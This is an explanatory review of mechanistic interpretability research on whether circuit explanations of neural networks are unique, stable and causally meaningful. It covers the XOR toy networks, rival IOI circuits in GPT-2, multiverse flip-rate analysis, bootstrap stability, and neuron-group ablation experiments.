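Méloux and colleagues looked for all of these ambiguities in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including

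(A or B) and not (A and B),

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

The circuit-first search tested every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed. A subnetwork counted as a valid circuit if it gave the right answer on all the test data, and 85 did. Each neuron in these circuits was then interpreted as a logic gate. An interpretation was valid if each neuron's activations could be divided into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1, so that its value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

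A smaller network with invented weights shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 0.5), and its output is 3h₁ − 4h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each hidden unit takes a low, a middle or a high value. It computes "A or B" if we count the middle value as 1, and "A and B" if we count it as 0. We can therefore interpret h₁ as "or" and h₂ as "and", or the other way round, and both interpretations fit every row of the table.

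An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose we run the network on inputs 0 and 1 but replace h₁ with its value for inputs 0 and 0. The output becomes 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which counts as 0. We would expect this if h₁ is "or", because "or" is false for 0 and 0. If h₁ is "and", the output should have stayed at 1, because "and" is false for both pairs of inputs, so this interpretation fails.

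Such swaps do not always narrow the explanations to one. In their algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues required the network to respond to every swap as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons, with perfect matches for both. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of forum posts about similar networks, reports that counterfactual tests distinguish circuits better than observation or intervention alone.

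The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one unnecessary connection, and the same algorithm counts again if it fits a different set of neurons. But two different algorithms also fit the network, so the ambiguity goes beyond these minor variants.

Keeping only the simplest explanations also left more than one. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

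No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, even though the researchers skipped the densest circuits. The median number of matches from the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease levelled off after four gates. This is some reason to expect less ambiguity in language models, which have to do many tasks with the same components. The XOR network also has only two binary inputs, so a circuit only has to give the right output for four combinations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

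### Circuits that barely overlap

Finding two good circuits for the same behaviour is enough to show that neither is unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used an algorithm that learns which edges to keep while setting all the others to zero. After it found one circuit, they ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same edges.

For IOI, this produced two circuits, A and B, that chose the right name on every test prompt. A has 1,158 edges and B has 1,289. They share only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit, which is about twice the 46 that two random sets of these sizes would be expected to share. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0%.

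They also ran the search 20 times for IOI. With the overlap penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all 20. They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, so the small part that the circuits share accounts for much of their performance.

The researchers then reduced the circuit from 11 edges to three, and it was still 86.7% accurate. They form a chain from the input, through the first MLP and the attention head L10H7, to the output. L10H7 is the copy suppression head, which normally lowers the right name's logit in IOI. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information that would let it choose where to attend, so it should attend to all the tokens equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John"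 more. If this explanation is correct, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that differs from what the head does in the full model.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. When they excluded the edges from the search, they could not find a circuit for IOI with more than 80% accuracy. They did find accurate circuits when they treated sentences that begin "When Mary and John" separately from those that begin "When John and Mary", with John as the giver in both. But within each group, the right name is always in the same position. A circuit could succeed by always outputting the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated. These circuits are therefore weak evidence that the model can do IOI without the three edges.

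Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three edges form a single chain, so removing one should already break it.

The score also affects how different the circuits look. Chen and colleagues ran another algorithm, Edge Pruning, several times on IOI. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. They suggest that the stricter goal keeps edges that have little to do with the task. Alternatively, choosing between two names may be so easy that many unrelated sets of edges can do it.

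Paired circuits overlapped much more in their components than in the edges connecting them. This is partly because the algorithm limits the number of edges but not the number of components, so each circuit may include a large share of the model's heads and MLPs.

### Why different edges can add up to the same answer

Chen and colleagues explain these results with a counting argument. Suppose edges a, b, c and d add 2, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 to the logit difference. The sets {a, b} and {c, d} share no edges, but both add up to 3. A large model has a huge number of possible edge sets and a limited range of totals, so some sets must have nearly the same total.

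Their theorem makes this precise under four assumptions:

1. The outputs of components simply add up, with no normalisation, and removed edges contribute zero.
2. The effect of keeping a set of edges is close to the sum of their separate effects.
3. On every prompt, the model's top token leads the next by at least some margin, and running a circuit instead of the model changes each logit by less than half that margin.
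4. There are two edge sets with little overlap whose total effects nearly match on every prompt.

If all four assumptions hold, both circuits give the same answer as the model on every prompt. But the third assumption already requires the circuits to stay close to the model, and the fourth requires two matching sets to exist. It would not be enough for the circuits to match each other. In the example, each pair of edges gives a logit difference of 3, while the full model gives 6, so both pairs choose the right name but neither reproduces the model's score.

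The proof includes a counting condition that would guarantee matching sets. Suppose we sort circuits into bins so that circuits in the same bin have nearly the same effects on every prompt. The condition holds if the average bin contains more circuits than the number that overlap too much with any given circuit. Each new prompt multiplies the number of bins, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

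As a rough calculation, suppose each prompt gives one number, which can fall into any of 100 ranges. For circuits with about 1,200 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges and an overlap of at most 4.1%, the condition holds for about five prompts and then fails. Matching circuits may still exist for larger sets of prompts, but the counting argument no longer proves that they do.

The theorem does not cover the circuits that researchers usually publish. GPT-2 normalises its residual stream, and researchers often test circuits with mean ablation or resampling instead of zero ablation. Removing more than 95% of the edges is also such a large change that adding up the separate effects may approximate it poorly. The theorem shows how rival circuits could arise, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

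### Different circuits for common and rare words

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with different edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found differences without such a search, when only the words in its copying task changed. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word.

The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. They made prompts from each band, plus a fifth set that drew on all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. For each of the five conditions, they generated three datasets and used ACDC to find a circuit in each of the five Pythia models. The table gives the circuits' average overlap and average accuracy.

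| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared little more than a third of their edges. But circuits from two datasets in the same band differed almost as much, so most of the variation is not due to how common the words are. The circuits also worked nearly as well on words from other bands as on words from their own.

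In one exception not visible in the averages, the 1.4B model's circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but those from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. They repeated the main tests with subject-verb agreement. The circuits again transferred well between bands, but those for rare words were neither consistently larger nor better at transferring.

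To test whether the circuits compute the answer in the same way, which high accuracy alone would not show, the researchers patched in the full model's last-token state from another prompt. In every model except the smallest, the output changed to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones. This is good evidence that by this point the model represents the answer in the same form for common and rare words. It is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, which could differ and still produce the same kind of state.

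The researchers also could not distinguish circuits that use the same edge at different token positions, because ACDC kept or removed each edge for the whole prompt. They did not look for differences between features inside the same component either.

### Rivals, variants or parallel routes

Finding a second circuit that is sufficient for a task is a serious problem for researchers who claim to have found the one mechanism the model uses, but it does not contradict the weaker claim that the first circuit is sufficient under a particular test. Chen and colleagues similarly regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, but object to calling any one of them the mechanism for a task.

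Méloux and colleagues point out that some purposes do not require a unique explanation. It may be enough for an explanation to predict a model's behaviour or help control it. They give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. This comparison suits interpretations that no experiment can distinguish. It fits less well when two circuits have different edges, because researchers can remove the edges of one and observe the effect.

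Another response is that rival circuits are often variants of one mechanism. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites earlier research in which a model's algorithm and component types stayed the same during training, even as the individual heads changed. The copying experiment also supports this response. If the response is right, "the model copies the word that followed the earlier match" may be a reliable explanation, while the exact edges in the diagram are only one way to represent it.

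Researchers have to check whether the circuits in each set are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits from different but defensible analyses and found that they were not interchangeable.

Another possibility is that the model runs several mechanisms in parallel. Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits are all active in the intact model, unlike backup heads that take over after an ablation. But they tested each circuit with all other edges set to zero. This shows that each circuit can choose the right name by itself, but it doesn't show that the full model uses each one as a separate route.

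The three possibilities predict different results.

| If the two circuits are | On new prompts | When researchers remove one from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of one mechanism | They make the same mistakes as each other and as the model | The behaviour fails if both rely on the edges removed |
| Parallel mechanisms | They may disagree, especially where their methods should give different answers | The behaviour mostly survives until researchers remove both |
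| Products of a weak test | They fail in ways the model does not, or match only the score used to find them | The result is hard to predict |

The existing results give little evidence of two independent routes in IOI. When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remained. We would expect an independent route to keep choosing the right name. Either both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model interferes with B once A is gone. The search also favoured circuits whose removal stops the behaviour, so it may have selected edges that many routes depend on.

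Restoring the 96 shared edges while leaving out the rest of A would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the shared edges would be the likely bottleneck. Researchers could also test both circuits on sentences where the model makes mistakes, since two circuits that are always right on easy prompts may behave differently on harder ones.

In the copying experiment, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the others. This is also evidence against a fully separate second route. But circuits for the same model shared many edges, so removing one damaged the others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore leaves open whether the models have parallel routes, and notes that settling the question would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

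Whether a behaviour has one circuit may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives redundant pathways as one reason circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

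## Whether two analysts reach the same explanation

Chen and colleagues found rival circuits for IOI by searching for them, but analysts can also reach different explanations unintentionally. Two researchers studying the same behaviour in the same model must each choose a discovery method, a type of ablation, a score and a cut-off, and each choice usually has several reasonable options. If these choices change the explanation, a published circuit depends partly on who did the analysis.

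### Running every defensible analysis

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned that researchers who can choose between analyses without disclosing the choice can make almost any result look significant. To address this, Steegen and colleagues later proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list every setting a competent analyst could defend, run all the combinations, and report how often the conclusion changes.

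The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that reach different conclusions. Suppose four analysts report explanations A, A, B and C. Each can be paired with any of the other three, which gives 12 ordered pairs. The two analysts who reported A account for the only two pairs that agree, so the flip rate is

1 − 2/12 ≈ 83%.

In general, if N analyses include n that reach a particular conclusion,

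flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the conclusions. The maximum depends on how many conclusions are possible. With nine equally common ones, two analyses would still agree about one time in nine, so the flip rate would be about 89%.

*Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Pravin Mahale, applies this method to IOI in GPT-2 small. The grid varies seven choices: the discovery objective, ablation type, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random sample of prompts. Mahale took every option from published code and registered the plan before running the main experiment, which rules out choosing settings to suit the result. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one discovery objective crashed on every attempt, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim. In the rest, no circuit met the threshold.

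A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mainly uses (early, middle or late) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers.

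Mahale considers these two claims contradictory. They conflict somewhat less than their labels suggest, because the published IOI circuit runs from heads in the first layers to heads near the output, and any claim that names only one part of the model leaves out some of that circuit.

Mahale also calculated how often the claims would differ if all analysts agreed on one setting.

| What the analysts agree on | Flip rate |
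|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a metric helped more than agreeing on any of the other six choices, but circuit size mattered far more. Analysts in this grid do not choose the size directly, since it depends on the threshold and the other settings. Of the circuits, 2,492 had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000. The median overlap between circuits was only 4%, partly because their sizes differed so much. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges, and nearly a fifth of all pairs matched these two sizes.

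The 27.1% figure is an average over circuit sizes with very different results. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges always gave the same claim. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

Discovered circuits still gave more consistent claims than random sets of edges. With size fixed, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The advantage came from small circuits, where the rates at 20 edges were 34% for discovered circuits and 66% for random ones. Above a few hundred edges, random circuits gave more consistent claims, but only because a large random set includes nearly every component and so always produces the same description.

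### Whether the circuits share a mechanism

However, the circuits might be different forms of one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found for a copying task. The flip rate would then reflect only which form each analysis returned.

Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They matched on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

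kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts will both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of prompts by chance. Kappa corrects for this, so 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the observed agreement is 60%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.05. In Mahale's experiment it was 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

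This does not mean that the model has many different mechanisms for IOI, because some of the circuits barely worked. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on their size, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. Two circuits that do little better than guessing will make unrelated mistakes whatever mechanism the model uses.

The grid may also include circuits that a careful analyst would reject. More than half of the claims came from one metric, comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing a circuit harms the model. A circuit can do well on this test without being able to perform the task alone. In all but 13 of 3,960 cases, a circuit passed the comprehensiveness test, while only 877 cases had one that passed the sufficiency test, which measures how well a circuit works by itself. However, the grid leaves out some defensible options, such as optimal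 ablation. Mahale therefore calls the flip rate a lower bound, but adding options could also lower the rate if they mostly produced the most common claim.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m with a smaller grid, along with the criteria for a successful replication. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

### Why discovered circuits vary

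Researchers usually want to know which edges matter on average across all prompts of some kind, but they can only measure a sample of those prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) therefore treat a discovered circuit as an estimate that could have differed with other data. All three also worked on the earlier study that counted explanations of XOR networks.

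They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, for the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With edge attribution patching, a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

An edge's average effect can be reliable even if the effect varies between prompts. The uncertainty in the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation equals the average, 100 independent prompts reduce the uncertainty to 10% of the average. This is enough to distinguish an edge with an effect of 2 from one with an effect of 1, but not 1.00 from 0.95. When a cut-off falls among edges with similar effects, a new sample of prompts can therefore change which ones enter the circuit, even if the strongest edges stay in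 it.

Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. They also tried newly generated and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average overlap for IOI.

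| Model | Bootstrapped prompts | Newly generated prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Surprisingly, bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new prompts did. A bootstrapped dataset repeats some prompts and typically contains about 63% of the originals, which adds noise. The circuits it produced were also much worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, they gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from newly generated prompts. Some of the low overlap may therefore come from searches that failed to find a working circuit.

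Changing the settings of the circuit-finding method produced very different circuits that were almost equally faithful. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts and which replacement activations it uses. One version returned a circuit with 28 edges and the other a circuit with 10, and the two shared only three edges. The circuits differed from the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either. The circuit also changed with the amount of random noise the researchers added to the token vectors to corrupt prompts.

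However, these analyses did not choose edges arbitrarily. Across 330 circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 small, with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared, and the most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits could share a stable core while their less important edges vary. They add that more data or better estimates could reduce some of this instability but would not solve the identifiability problem.

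Better estimates of an edge's effect can make circuits more consistent across samples of prompts. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the output's sensitivity to an edge over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the edge's activation. In an invented example, the activation rises by 0.1 in one step, when the sensitivity is 4, and by 0.9 in the next, when the sensitivity is 0. The edge's actual effect is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4, but EAP-IG estimates 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, which multiplies the sensitivity by the change at each step and adds the results, giving 0.4. Across samples of 1,000 prompts with the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

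Other studies report moderate to very high stability. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how models represent whether something is alive, and found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three runs on different data. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to reduce toxic text and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B. Across two samples, its toxicity circuits overlapped by 0.77 and its sycophancy circuits by 0.58, while their effect on the model hardly changed. The similar effect is weak evidence that the circuits share a mechanism, because the method averages over all the features in a circuit and so depends little on individual edges.

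*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a discovery method whose circuits are mathematically guaranteed to stay stable under limited changes to the dataset. Overlap between runs stayed above 0.95, but the tests used image classifiers rather than language models. A stable method could also return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Two explanations of one network

Analysts can study the same network on the same task and still disagree about what the network computes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) bases its case for auditing on such a disagreement, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same type of network and a third found that both were partly right.

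The network is much simpler than a language model. It takes two rearrangements of five items and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to applying one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements make 14,400 pairs, so researchers can test every input.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Each rearrangement can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with every possible answer. Two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the parts of the network that they considered noise did not harm performance.

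Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that each neuron helps test a simple fact about the answer, such as whether it moves the item in place 1 to place 5. The test works as follows:

1. The rearrangement that happens first moves the item from place 1 to some place k.
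2. The rearrangement that happens next moves the item in some place j to place 5.
3. The combined rearrangement moves the item from place 1 to place 5 only if j and k are the same.

The neuron can check this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5, then subtracting k's value from j's. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If j is place 4 and k is place 2, the result is −2 − 2 = −4. ReLU also turns −4 into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish the two cases. The network can identify the answer by combining many such tests. The sets of rearrangements that pass or fail these tests together are called cosets.

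This account suggests that the network would work better if its neurons kept the size of negative numbers. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the network's average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account does not predict. They also showed that the logits had seemed to support matrix multiplication because counting the cosets a candidate shares with the right answer produces scores that correlate with those the matrix account predicts.

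Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both papers had missed. The weights do reflect the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described, but in these networks the matrices act by shuffling a small set of vectors. The main example has five vectors, and a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. This structure explains both why each neuron's weights match one family of matrices and why they are constant on cosets. The earlier papers described individual neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

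Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs about the network's accuracy. They used each explanation to build an idealised network, then calculated how far the real network could differ from it. If the idealised network scores the right answer above the others by more than this difference, the real network must also score it highest. A good explanation should make it possible to prove high accuracy with less computation than testing every input.

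Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, which averaged 100% accuracy when tested on every input. The coset explanation alone could not guarantee that any network got a single answer right. The new explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing neurons for some pairs of vectors.

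A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may weaken the result. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and got similar results, so those interventions were weak evidence for the explanation.

Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods that made the two papers incomparable. This is misleading because all three papers used the same task and architecture. The original disagreement was mainly about what the patterns in the weights meant, so agreeing on settings in advance would not have resolved it.

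### Proposals for reporting and auditing

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrapped datasets, then reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits and how much their error varies. They tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Researchers should also justify their settings, show how other reasonable settings change the circuit, and vary the strength of the corruption. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which could give readers a stable core instead of one arbitrary version of the circuit.

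Mahale proposes a rule for circuit explanations filed under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. Under the proposed rule, a provider would list the defensible settings with a citation for each, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report the share of settings that support the most common claim. A regulator would accept that claim only if the share reached a chosen level, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The most common IOI claim, at 41.1%, would fail at all three. Regulators would not have to decide which setting is correct. However, a provider could raise the share by listing only settings that agree, and a claim could pass because every setting has the same flaw.

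Lan and colleagues propose a more general system for checking interpretability research after publication: an online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism that would not make a full paper. The community would develop guidelines from this material and revise them as methods change. The platform would also record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, so that it could warn people who rely on the claim if an assumption turned out to be false.

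Lan and colleagues anticipate the objection that standards could discourage new methods, and propose keeping the requirements minimal. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound. The larger practical problem is that the platform depends on volunteers, who currently get little credit for checking other people's work. They hope public records of reviews and replications will help, but they have not yet tested the idea with users.

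AI agents could do some of this work. *The Story is Not the Science* introduces an agent that evaluates interpretability studies by examining their code and data as well as the paper. Lan and colleagues also suggest using agents to rerun experiments and trace the claims that a result depends on, while people check the agents' output for errors and invented findings.

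## From a faithful description to a causal explanation

Even if every analyst found the same circuit, they could all be wrong about what it does. Circuit papers usually offer a causal explanation, such as "the model gave this answer because these components recognised the film". Researchers support it by changing the components and observing that the answer changes. This shows that the components affect the answer, but several explanations may predict the same change.

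### Eighteen neurons and the Lion King

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons in a language model directly, without a stand-in. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function.

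One demonstration in the essay uses a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, which the model answers correctly with "Scar". Researchers used an attribution graph to find a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons. When they removed the group, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

This is good evidence that the group matters for this riddle, because removing the same number of other neurons did much less damage. But it leaves several questions open:

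- Necessity: would removing four of the neurons, or ten, have been enough?
- Uniqueness: could a different group have produced the same change?
- Content: do the neurons carry information about *The Lion King*, or something that the model needs for any riddle of this kind?
- Transfer: does the group have the same effect on a rephrased riddle, or on other questions?

The group's label doesn't establish what its neurons represent. Researchers often label a neuron by the text that activates it, which may not reveal what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.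 They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a result obtained by changing 18 may not be typical.

### A group that matters without carrying the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, by Ömer Tekin Yavuz, investigates these questions in smaller models because Yavuz did not have enough memory to run the 32-billion-parameter model. The results therefore do not apply directly to Goodfire's 18 neurons. The experiments use groups of 12 neurons, so Yavuz could test all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group.

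In one task, Qwen3-0.6B chooses between two capitals, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each of ten questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons with a large effect on the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. The table shows how much the margin fell when Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations.

| Replacement | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
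| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons instead | 0% |

The neurons' activations are almost the same on every question. They are typically about 2.5 in size and differ from their average by only about 0.1. Setting them to zero removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, while inserting values from another question leaves that signal in place.

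The group would have passed most of the usual checks. Its effect was large compared with that of random neurons and carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, setting the group to zero still lowered the margin by 24%. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, whatever the country, though a researcher who found the group with a question about France might have called them "Paris" neurons.

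Inserting values from other questions is a control in which the prompts have the same form but different content. It tests whether the neurons' values on this particular prompt matter, whereas the random-neuron control tests whether any other neurons would have the same effect. The result depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. All the prompts here ask about capitals, so the neurons could still carry the information that the question is about capitals.

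A similar control for the Goodfire demonstration would replace the 18 neurons' activations with their values on a riddle about another film. If the model still answered "Scar", the neurons would probably not carry information about *The Lion King* in particular. Yavuz notes that Goodfire does not specify in its public account how it removed the neurons. If the researchers set the activations to zero, they may have removed a constant signal, as in the capital task.

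### How much of the group a two-step answer needs

Yavuz also wrote 20 two-step questions, including "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using only the questions that each could answer reliably.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The intervention worked if the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the final one.

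| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the full group worked | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions on which 12 random neurons worked | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that worked for *The Lion King* | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Smallest subset that worked, across questions | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
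| Questions with two separate subsets that each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last row counts only questions on which the full group worked. For many of these questions, the 12 neurons contain two non-overlapping subsets, either of which is enough to change the answer. The group is therefore not a single unit that is needed in full.

The number of separate subsets depends partly on how strongly the model prefers its answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 when patched. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons will change the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin starts at 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Similarly, Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This result is tentative, because Yavuz chose the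 cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results.

The content-matched control gave a mixed result. When Yavuz inserted values from a different two-step question, the margin typically fell by 85–92%, which was not enough to change the answer. Values from the matching first step typically lowered it by 152–189%. So a large part of the effect may come from disrupting the neurons, whatever the new values mean. Even without any intervention, the models' typical mistake on these questions is to give the intermediate answer. One model, for example, answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. "Simba" may therefore be the answer a model gives when anything interferes with the second step.

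Other results suggest that the groups do carry some content. Inserting the first-step values raised the intermediate answer's logit by about as much as it lowered the final answer's, so the change did more than damage the right answer. When Yavuz patched each group on the other two-step questions, using values from those questions' own first steps, the margin typically fell by less than 20%. These groups are therefore fairly specific to their questions, unlike the neurons in the capital task.

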